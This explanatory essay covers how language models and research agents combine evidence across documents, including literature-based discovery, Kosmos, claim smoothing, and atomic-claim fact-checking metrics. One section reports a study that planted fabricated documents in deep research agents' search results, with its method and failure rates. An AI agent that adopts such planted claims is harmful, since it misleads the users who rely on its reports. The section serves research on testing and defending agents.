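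The mistake about Ankara was different. The distances were enough to rule out Istanbul, but the model's expectation of a famous city outweighed them.

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that one learning mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. They fine-tuned five models with seven to nine billion parameters on facts about invented people. If the people who lived in Paris also spoke French, the models inferred that someone else in Paris spoke French. But if the people in one country all happened to write programs in Java, the models tended to infer that a new resident did too. They could learn such a pattern from just four examples.

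The models ranked the possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. For the real link between cities and languages, the expected answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. Huang and colleagues also tested four invented links on each of the five models. Random guessing among the five answers of the right type would give an average rank of 2, and the models did better than that in 17 of these 20 cases.

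Huang and colleagues call the conclusion about Raul a hallucination, but it could also be called a reasonable guess, since everyone in the training data followed the pattern. Either way, someone who checked the training documents would find each one correct.

### What a search of the training data misses

Suppose a company called Kestrel Looms keeps the location of a new factory secret and refers to the factory as Site 9. A model's training data includes thousands of Kestrel's freight records, each giving the distance from a depot to Site 9. Every record is accurate and looks harmless. If the model infers that Site 9 is in Dundee, an auditor who searches the data for that claim won't find it. Deleting any one record would probably make no difference, because the model could still infer the location from the others.

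The model could also be wrong. If Site 9 is in Arbroath, a smaller town about 25 km from Dundee, the model might still answer "Dundee", as GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul" for Ankara. An auditor looking for the source of the mistake would find only accurate records. Checking the answer against a few of those records might not expose the mistake either, because no distance would be off by more than about 25 km.

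Filters have a similar weakness if they evaluate each document separately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes text related to biological threats from training data. The filter inspects a document more closely only if it contains more than two blocklisted terms, so about 92% of pretraining documents get no further check. Such a filter can catch documents that relate to a dangerous fact without stating it, which a search for the fact would miss. But it can't catch a document that seems relevant only when considered together with many others.

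Removing more documents would help, but it would also discard useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discusses filtering individual tokens, because unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents and removing a whole document wastes the rest of it. But a more precise filter might leave more of the indirect evidence in place.

Even the number of copies of a document can matter. The coin task had only 120 different documents, and some appeared more often than others. An auditor who removed duplicates before reading would see equal numbers of heads and tails for every coin.

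When a model states a fact that a search can't find in its training data, it hasn't necessarily inferred that fact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was absent from their data. They may have learned it from passages that nobody had noticed. Treutlein and colleagues could rule this out because they had made up the code names themselves.

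Auditors can also question the model, but they have to know what to ask, and someone who has never heard of Site 9 is unlikely to ask where it is. A direct question may also fail to reveal what the model has learned. GPT-3.5 did better than chance at placing bets on the biased coins, but it couldn't distinguish a biased coin from a fair one when asked. Tracing an output back to training documents might help, although the influence could be spread over thousands of documents.

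### Small tasks and real training data

It is unclear how often models make such inferences from ordinary training data. Treutlein and colleagues' documents all had a similar format and contained little besides the relevant observations. In pretraining, the same observations would be scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents, which could make the inference harder. They point out that the greater variety of real text could also make it easier. In 2024, they thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning than their tasks required. Their results for GPT-4 suggest that this may not hold for stronger models.

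A more recent experiment did not produce the expected inference. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on about 100 examples each. One learned to name favourite teams from coastal US states, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal version would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions changed their answers to political questions, but mostly in similar ways and with no clear lean in either direction. They also became less coherent, which may explain some of the changes. A favourite team is weak evidence of someone's politics, so this was a harder test than the distances to Paris, which identify a single place.

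## Conclusions drawn from many documents

People joined facts from unconnected documents long before language models existed. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the essay "Undiscovered Public Knowledge". Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, explains that Swanson used the phrase for implicit links between bodies of published work that are logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", which roughly means that their authors don't cite one another.

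Swanson published a medical example the same year. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Some papers linked fish oil to less viscous blood, and others linked Raynaud's to unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, and said nobody had proposed this before.

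His method became known as literature-based discovery, and researchers describe it with three letters:

1. A is related to B (fish oil lowers blood viscosity).
2. B is related to C (people with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood).
3. So A may be related to C (fish oil may help people with Raynaud's).

B is a bridge entity, like Agnes Pell in the Kestrel reply. The MedHop questions about drug interactions follow the same pattern, with a protein as B.

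Later programs automated the search. In open discovery, a program starts with A, looks for every B related to it, and then for every C related to those Bs. In closed discovery, it starts with both A and C and looks for a B that could connect them. If fish oil is related to 100 things and each of those is related to 100 others, open discovery can produce up to 10,000 possible conclusions, most of which may be worthless.

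### Why "affects" does not chain

If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then Anna must be older than Carl. The relation "affects" doesn't chain as reliably. Suppose Kestrel Looms puts up a new sign at its mill. The sign affects the mill by changing how it looks, and the mill affects the river by discharging dye into it. But the sign doesn't affect the river, because the two facts are about different features of the mill.

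The same mistake is harder to spot in medicine. Two papers may both discuss "blood viscosity", but one may report measurements of whole blood and the other only of plasma, the liquid part. A program that matches the words would still link the two papers.

The conclusion can be false even when both facts are about exactly the same thing. The temperature outside a house affects how much the heating runs, and how much the heating runs affects the temperature indoors. But if the thermostat works well, the temperature outside has almost no effect on the temperature indoors, because the heating compensates for it. The body has many such control systems, so a drug can change B without changing C, even though B affects C.

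Statistical relations don't chain reliably either. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together perfectly). If r₁ is the correlation between A and B, and r₂ is the correlation between B and C, then the lowest possible correlation between A and C is:

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6, which would be a strong correlation in much medical research, this comes to −0.28. A and C could therefore be unrelated, or one could tend to fall as the other rises. A and C are certain to be positively correlated only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1, for example if both correlations are above about 0.71.

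Doctors at Albany Medical College tested Swanson's suggestion on 32 patients. Their double-blind trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), randomly assigned the patients to 12 capsules of fish oil a day or to an olive-oil placebo. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". He took this as support for his main point, that unconnected bodies of research can yield new knowledge.

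The result is encouraging, but one trial of 32 people can't settle the question. The trial also mixed patients who had primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, with patients who had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease.

The trial also tested only the link between fish oil (A) and Raynaud's (C). The doctors expected a benefit partly because the fatty acids in fish oil improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. Fish oil could therefore help people with Raynaud's even if changes in blood viscosity play no part. Swanson's conclusion would then be right although his intermediate step was wrong, just as a model can name the right currency after placing Billy Giles's death in the wrong city.

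### Kosmos

Language models can now search for such connections in far more papers than one person could read. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI scientist" of the same name, developed by Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it works in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, its agents carry out up to ten tasks, such as analysing part of the data or searching the literature. Kosmos adds their findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run. It then produces three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of analysis.

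To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked outside scientists to label each one "Supported" or "Refuted". They gave percentages, which fit the following counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

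A synthesis statement interprets the data and the literature together, so it is usually a combined claim. Kosmos's lower score on these statements suggests that it is worse at combining findings than at producing them, but 19 statements are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the synthesis score is roughly 36% to 77%. If the scientists had accepted five more of these statements, the score would have been 84%, about the same as for the other two types.

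The scientists also had to judge each statement without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They labelled a statement "Refuted" if their own analysis or literature search gave a different result. This stopped them from simply trusting Kosmos's citations, but a reasonable difference in method could then count as an error. They had no label such as "plausible but unproven", which would fit many scientific interpretations.

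One of Kosmos's discoveries shows how an interpretation can go further than the data. Researchers who had found that cooling protected mice from brain injury gave Kosmos measurements of chemicals in the animals' brains. Kosmos found that levels of several nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) had risen, while levels of the substances they can be recycled from had fallen. It also found papers that describe recycling as a way for cells to save energy in the cold. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides. The human researchers had reached the same conclusion in work that Kosmos had not seen.

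Kosmos then went further than the human researchers by concluding that the brains were not making nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't establish this. The measurements showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Kosmos's calculations were correct, so checking them would not reveal that the conclusion was unsupported.

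### An independent audit

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They checked each one against random genes in the same data and concluded that one was well supported, one uncertain and one false.

Nusrat and Nusrat rejected one hypothesis from Kosmos, that cells with more active damage-response genes before radiation would have a stronger p53 response afterwards. The protein p53 switches on protective genes when DNA is damaged. The dataset had complete data for only four types of cell, and among these the correlation was weakly negative (−0.40). They then drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, and 75.6% of the sets had a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

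Four types of cell can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those orderings give a perfect correlation (one positive and one negative), so even a perfect correlation would occur by chance one time in 12. By the usual standards of statistics, this dataset couldn't have established the claim whatever it contained, and for the same reason it can't show that the claim is false.

Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos justified the hypothesis with known biology, since damage signals do activate p53. But the fact that these genes affect p53 does not necessarily mean that more of them will produce more p53 activity, for the same reasons as with the thermostat.

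The best-supported hypothesis was about a gene called CDO1. In 16 breast cancer cell lines, the gene's activity before radiation had a correlation of 0.70 with how strongly a group of other genes responded. Only 0.39% of random genes had a correlation at least that strong. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Nusrat and Nusrat tested CDO1 on the same data Kosmos had used to find it. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out in those data, it would still stand out when they were checked again. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would make a better test. Kosmos had also proposed a second gene, OGT, but about a third of random genes did as well.

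The uncertain hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes could predict how soon prostate cancer would return after treatment. Given two patients, the 12-gene score identified the one whose cancer returned sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random sets of 12 genes did as well. But 37% did at least as well by a second measure, the size of the difference in risk.

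Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. The audit does show that finding the weakness in its p53 hypothesis took a new analysis of the data. Checking Kosmos's citations would not have been enough, because the hypothesis fits well-known biology.

### Smoothing over mixed evidence

Kosmos's reports join a few findings into an explanation. Most deep research agents also aggregate a great deal of evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied a common fault in the resulting verdicts, which they call smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it is drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

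They measure smoothing with SmoothScore, a series of steps carried out by language models:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keep any qualifications.
2. Go through the full text of every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. Group the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
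4. Score each conclusion from 1 to 5 by how much it would have to change to match the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stay as it is, and a 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means something important has to change, such as its scope or how confident it sounds. A 4 means it has to become much narrower or explicitly mixed, and a 5 means it needs replacing.

One of their test questions asked which of two ways for an AI model to generate images looked more promising. The model can break an image into tokens and predict them one by one, as it does with words, or it can use diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. In a report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose token prediction over an approach centred on Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model.

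SmoothScore grouped the evidence under aspects such as performance and fit with how language models are trained. The report had cited a paper on Emu3, which uses tokens. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but SDXL scored higher on GenEval, an automatic test. In other cited papers, diffusion or a mixture of the two approaches needed less computing power. The evidence showed that tokens were a workable and fast-improving approach, but not that they were more promising overall, so the conclusion scored 4. A reader who checked the Emu3 paper would have found that people preferred Emu3's images, as the report implied.

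The score does not depend on counting findings for and against. Another report concluded that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training models to reason. SmoothScore found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 against, yet the conclusion scored only 2. Much of the evidence against it showed that other methods also work, or that reinforcement learning struggles when there is no automatic way to check the answers, and neither prevents a method from being mainstream.

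### How often agents overstate their conclusions

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. For every system on every dataset, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was between 85% and 93%. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, which has 65 questions about AI research. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents, and the GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search.

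| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | Unknown |

Scores of 5 were rare, so most of these conclusions had some basis in the sources. Some generalized a result from one setting, and others used words like "definitively proves" about an open question. Some combined findings that nobody had tested together. For example, one report described three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and concluded that using all three would let huge models run without becoming slow. Each technique can help in some settings, but each also has drawbacks, and no cited document reported testing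 them together.

The wording of the question also mattered. Asking which of two approaches is more promising encourages the model to pick one, and it may then leave out evidence against its choice. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a related result: *DeepTRACE* (2026) found that deep research agents often gave one-sided answers to debatable questions.

On this dataset, Gemini's reports cited an average of 39 documents and Luna's about nine. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more. Among reports by the same system, the link was weak overall and varied in direction, although Sol's reports with more citations did tend to smooth more. The number of documents is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of smoothing.

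SmoothScore also counts only the documents that a report cites as evidence. A report that cited papers from just one side of a debate could get a score of 1 for a conclusion that most experts would reject. This may favor systems that cite fewer documents, because a smaller set is less likely to include a contrary finding.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5, which assigned the final scores, agreed with one of them about as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and a score within one point 93% of the time.

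GPT-5 and this researcher agreed less on which conclusions had a serious problem. The researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more. The percentages in the table could therefore be too high, although GPT-5 may also have missed some smoothed conclusions. Other models were harsher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the researcher only 19% of the time and usually scored higher.

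The ranking of systems seems more reliable than the percentages. The 73 conclusions came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research, and the researcher and all three judging models ranked Luna first, DR Tulu second and Gemini third. But the gap between Luna and Gemini was much larger in GPT-5's scores (1.33 points) than in the researcher's (0.75). GPT-5 and Luna are both OpenAI models, so a judge from another company, or more human scores, would make the comparison more convincing.

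### Whether reading the sources helps

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search snippets, typically of about 585 characters. A snippet may include a paper's main result but not the limitations stated later. The figures for the two Claude models are less certain, because their search tool returns encrypted page content and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it the models had read.

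Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading more would help by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents in the context. They also tried adding instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more across 61 questions.

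| What the model had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they more than halved the share for both models. This makes sense because a model can't report limitations it hasn't read, and it may leave out those it has read unless asked to include them. However, the instructions closely match what SmoothScore penalizes, so part of the improvement may come from telling the models what the test measures.

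The better reports still took positions. In an earlier report on AI systems that keep learning new tasks, one model wrote that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". This scored 4, because some of the cited papers had succeeded by freezing parts of the network. The new report, written with the full documents and the instructions, still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed freezing as one way to do it. That conclusion scored 1.

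QUEST shows that opening pages is not enough. It opened 74% of the pages it cited, but 55% of its conclusions still scored 3 or more. A separate model reads each page and gives QUEST only the extracts that seem relevant to what it is looking for, which may filter out evidence against its conclusions.

### When one of the sources is false

In these tests, the agents' conclusions went further than their sources. An agent can also report its sources accurately and still be wrong because one of them is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the search results of deep research agents. They made up a conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, checked by hand that it was false, and had a language model write documents supporting it.

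One task was about simulating a catalyst in an electric field when its orientation is uncertain. The planted documents described a made-up new feature in a chemistry program. They claimed that it solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and was already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. They counted a final report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it. No reports failed without planted documents, but 54.7% failed with one. Adding more documents made little difference, with failure rates of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

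These rates don't show that the agents ignored contrary evidence. No real paper would deny the existence of a feature that somebody had just made up, so an agent might find one detailed document in favour and none against. A careful researcher would still be suspicious if a program's own documentation didn't mention a feature that nearly everyone in the field was said to use. As with the night train, the checker needs evidence that the cited documents give no reason to look for.

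A document's style influenced the agents. With three planted documents, the failure rate was 61.0% when they were written like scientific papers and 37.5% when they were written like social media posts, though both versions made the same claim. Well-known institutions were more persuasive than obscure ones, but the difference was smaller. A document's position in the search results had little effect.

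Timing had the largest effect. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before it wrote its report. After seeing the documents early, the agent may have found better evidence or dropped the claim as it continued its research.

Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. Its results aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results and supplied the documents as files instead. An agent may reasonably rely more on files its user provides than on pages it finds on the web.

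The three language models that ran the DeerFlow and WebThinker agents could identify the false documents when asked to check them, but often used them as evidence when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to web search, including these three, all judged it misleading.

Asking the agents to check their evidence helped only partly. DeerFlow's failure rate without defences was 60–76%, depending on the language model. Instructions to verify important claims before using them lowered it to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, one model's rate fell to 15%, but another's was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

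## Checking an answer one claim at a time

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with planted documents, one defence was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Many automatic checks of long texts work this way. A program splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It then looks for evidence for each claim and reports what share of the claims the evidence supports.

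Splitting an answer into claims makes sense because a sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. If a checker passed or failed whole sentences, a sentence with one wrong date would count the same as a sentence that was wrong throughout.

### The supported share

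Min and colleagues named their measure FActScore. Suppose A is the list of atomic claims in a text y, and C is a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is:

f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

Here |A| is the number of claims in the list. The sum adds 1 for each claim a that C supports and 0 for each claim it doesn't. If a biography contains 30 atomic claims and Wikipedia supports 24 of them, the score is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. A model's FActScore is its average score over many texts, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer.

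The formula depends on three stated assumptions: nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in C don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well, though they don't meet them perfectly. For example, one Wikipedia table listed a single award for a film's debut director, while the text mentioned "various" awards.

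Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people for about $4 per text. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

Min and colleagues also automated the check. One language model splits the text into claims, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model labels each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version of this automated check came within two percentage points of the human score.

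A model can count the supported claims in a text accurately and still misjudge individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual claims, but it usually erred by accepting unsupported ones, so its counts were often too high. The smaller model made more mistakes, but they were more evenly split between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. An accurate count is useful for comparing two systems, but correcting a biography requires knowing which claims are wrong.

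Later methods, including SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024), kept the same basic steps. These methods split a text into claims, check each claim against retrieved evidence and combine the results, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan explain in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025).

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tried to make checking cheaper. A short biography can contain 41 atomic claims, and comparing each with five passages takes 205 checks. They trained a model with 770 million parameters that checks whole sentences without splitting them into atomic claims. On about 13,000 claims from ten datasets, it scored 74.7% at less than a four-hundredth of the cost of GPT-4, which scored 75.3%. These scores average the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing would give 50%.

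To teach the model to combine information, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 take each atomic claim and write two sentences that supported it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences, and another version that left one out. The model had to learn that only the complete document supported the claim.

### Claims that need several documents

In those training examples, both sentences were in the same document. MiniCheck also tests a claim against one document at a time and accepts it if any single document fully supports it. By this rule, the claim that the founder of Kestrel Looms came from Dundee would fail, because neither the trade register nor the obituary fully supports it by itself.

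Splitting the reply wouldn't help either, because it is already a single short statement. A checker would first have to identify the bridge entity, Agnes Pell, and rewrite the reply as "Agnes Pell founded Kestrel Looms" and "Agnes Pell came from Dundee". Tang and colleagues note that a user could give their model several documents at once. None of their datasets required this, and they acknowledge that the datasets don't test reasoning over evidence spread across documents.

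People can make the same mistake. One of Min and colleagues' freelancers rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because the Wikipedia article on Arbore didn't mention it, although the article on the newspaper did.

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is an early test made up of about 26,000 claims, each of which needs evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers started with questions and answers from HotpotQA and rewrote them as statements. One statement was that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year. Workers then replaced "Patrick Carpentier" with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so that a checker needed a third article to identify him. They also replaced "Ford Fusion" with a description of the car that another driver uses, which meant the checker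 needed a fourth article.

These replacements made the evidence much harder to find. A keyword search that returned 100 articles found every article needed for 80% of the claims that required two, 39% of those that required three, and only 15% of those that required four. The best complete system found all the evidence and gave the right verdict for 14.9% of claims, compared with 81% for people. Current systems would probably do much better, especially those that search in rounds.

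HoVer also shows that it can be hard to establish that a combined claim is false. Jiang and colleagues originally asked workers to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence said that Christopher Nolan, an English director, had made *The Dark Knight* in 2010 (it actually came out in 2008). The claim could still be true despite this apparent contradiction, because Bale could have starred in another film that year.

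When another worker labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the original majority. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", which raised agreement to 90%. However, a reader can't tell from the merged label whether a claim is false or unproven.

### A biography of two men

A FActScore of 100% means that the source supports every atomic claim in a text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that the text as a whole can still be inaccurate, because true claims can be combined into a false account.

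When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Meta's language model Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer who was born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because each of its atomic claims matches one of the two articles. But a reader would think it describes one real man, when it combines facts about two.

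Citations alone would not expose the mistake. If each sentence cited its source article, a reader who checked would find the birth date in one article and the death date in the other, as stated. To catch the mistake, the reader would also have to notice that the articles are about different people. The Kestrel reply would have the same flaw if there were two people named Agnes Pell.

Chiang and Lee proposed a modified measure, D-FActScore, that works as follows:

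1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other information would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the person in Wikipedia who best fits each group.
4. Check all the claims in a group against that person's article only.

The score is again the number of supported claims divided by the total. In the Hanley biography, every claim goes into one group, so the swimmer's article can't support the birth date while the other man's article supports the death date.

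A biography of John Hemming, for example, began with a historian and explorer of that name, then gave him another man's school and a third man's physics degree. It scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. A text about two men called Joseph F. Smith, which described each man separately, scored 87% on both measures. D-FActScore doesn't penalize a text for covering several people as long as a reader can tell them apart.

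Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that belong to more than one person in Wikipedia. They gave each model five passages per name, with article titles that often distinguished the people, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
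| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. Llama's texts nearly always seemed to describe one person, but often combined details about two or more. D-FActScore was lower than FActScore by 16.4 points for Llama and 8.7 points for Tulu. Llama had the higher FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the passages. Tulu, which copied less but was better at keeping details about different people separate, had the higher D-FActScore.

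An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but underestimated the drop for Llama, at 8.9 points instead of 16.4.

These models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models confuse people who share a name. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on the model, so the Hanley biography would still score 100% if a newer model had written it.

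### True events in a false order

True statements about the right people can also mislead if they put events in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which Mike was violent before a breakup and before Amy went out with John. A false version puts the outing first, which suggests it provoked the violence. A checker that splits the story and separately checks whether Mike was violent and whether Amy went out with John will find both claims true and miss the false order.

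Zheng and colleagues created MontageLie, a set of 1,303 transcripts of television series and passages from books, with true and false summaries of each. To make the false summaries, a language model, GPT-4o mini, broke each true summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. The false summaries have four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5% to 15% are. Annotators who checked 200 of the false summaries judged that nearly all of them changed the story's meaning without changing the events.

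The researchers measured how well each checking method separated true summaries from false ones. They used AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true summary higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Average | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
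| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than guessing and usually gave high scores to both kinds of summary. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% when it read the whole summary, almost 14 points higher than when it judged the atomic claims separately. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the information that splitting removed. But 64.2% is still poor, so reading the whole text is not enough by itself. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better.

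DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method, which adds a check on the order of events. It separates events from descriptions that don't depend on order, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and calculates:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, E is the share of those events that the source supports, and D is the share of descriptions that it supports. O is 1 minus the share of pairs of supported events that are in the wrong order. Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%, while its FActScore is 100%.

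The extra step made DoveScore much better than FActScore but only about one point better than GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini at the hardest level. It also checks only the order of events, so it wouldn't catch the problem in the Hanley biography.

The statements in an answer may all be accurate and still give no support to the conclusion a reader draws from them. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes between whether each statement is true, how well the statements together support the conclusion, and whether a model that reads them accepts it.

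### Whether the list of parts is complete

The false summaries in MontageLie arguably do contain false statements. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to present each event as happening after the ones before it, so a summary in this form implies that Mike became violent after Amy's outing, which is false. FActScore could have caught this if the list of atomic claims had included that statement.

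The same defence works for the Hanley biography, which implies that the man born in 1936 and the man who died in 1970 are the same person. It also works for an example from Chiang and Lee, a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the "because" is false, and it disappears when a program splits the sentence in two.

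The view of meaning in *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) supports this defence. It treats a sentence as equivalent to all its smaller facts taken together, provided that those facts share a consistent interpretation. On this view, a sentence is true if all the facts listed for it are true, but only when the list includes every link between them and each name refers to the same thing throughout. A list of separate facts about Dick Hanley does not meet this condition.

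The principle is therefore defensible, but it doesn't help a checker much in practice. A text with 30 atomic claims has 435 possible pairs, and a misleading link could involve three or more claims. Most pairs have no important connection, so a program would need to recognize the ones that matter. That takes much of the understanding needed to check the whole text, and splitting the text was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

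### Asking a model to check combinations

CLATTER is a set of instructions for a language model that checks a claim against a document. The model splits the claim into parts and looks for a phrase in the document that supports or contradicts each one. It accepts the claim only if the document supports every part.

The instructions also require the model to evaluate combinations of parts. Eliav and colleagues explain why with a document about two women called Ann Jansson, one a former footballer and the other a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. A claim that the footballer won at the championships is wrong, but it splits into two parts that each seem to have support.

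Eliav and colleagues manually examined the models' reasoning on 40 claims. The models followed the instruction to check combinations but never found a contradiction this way. The paper doesn't report whether the sample contained any such contradictions, so the models may have missed them or there may have been none to find. Eliav and colleagues left combinations out of their main framework, and the final rule in the instructions refers only to individual parts.

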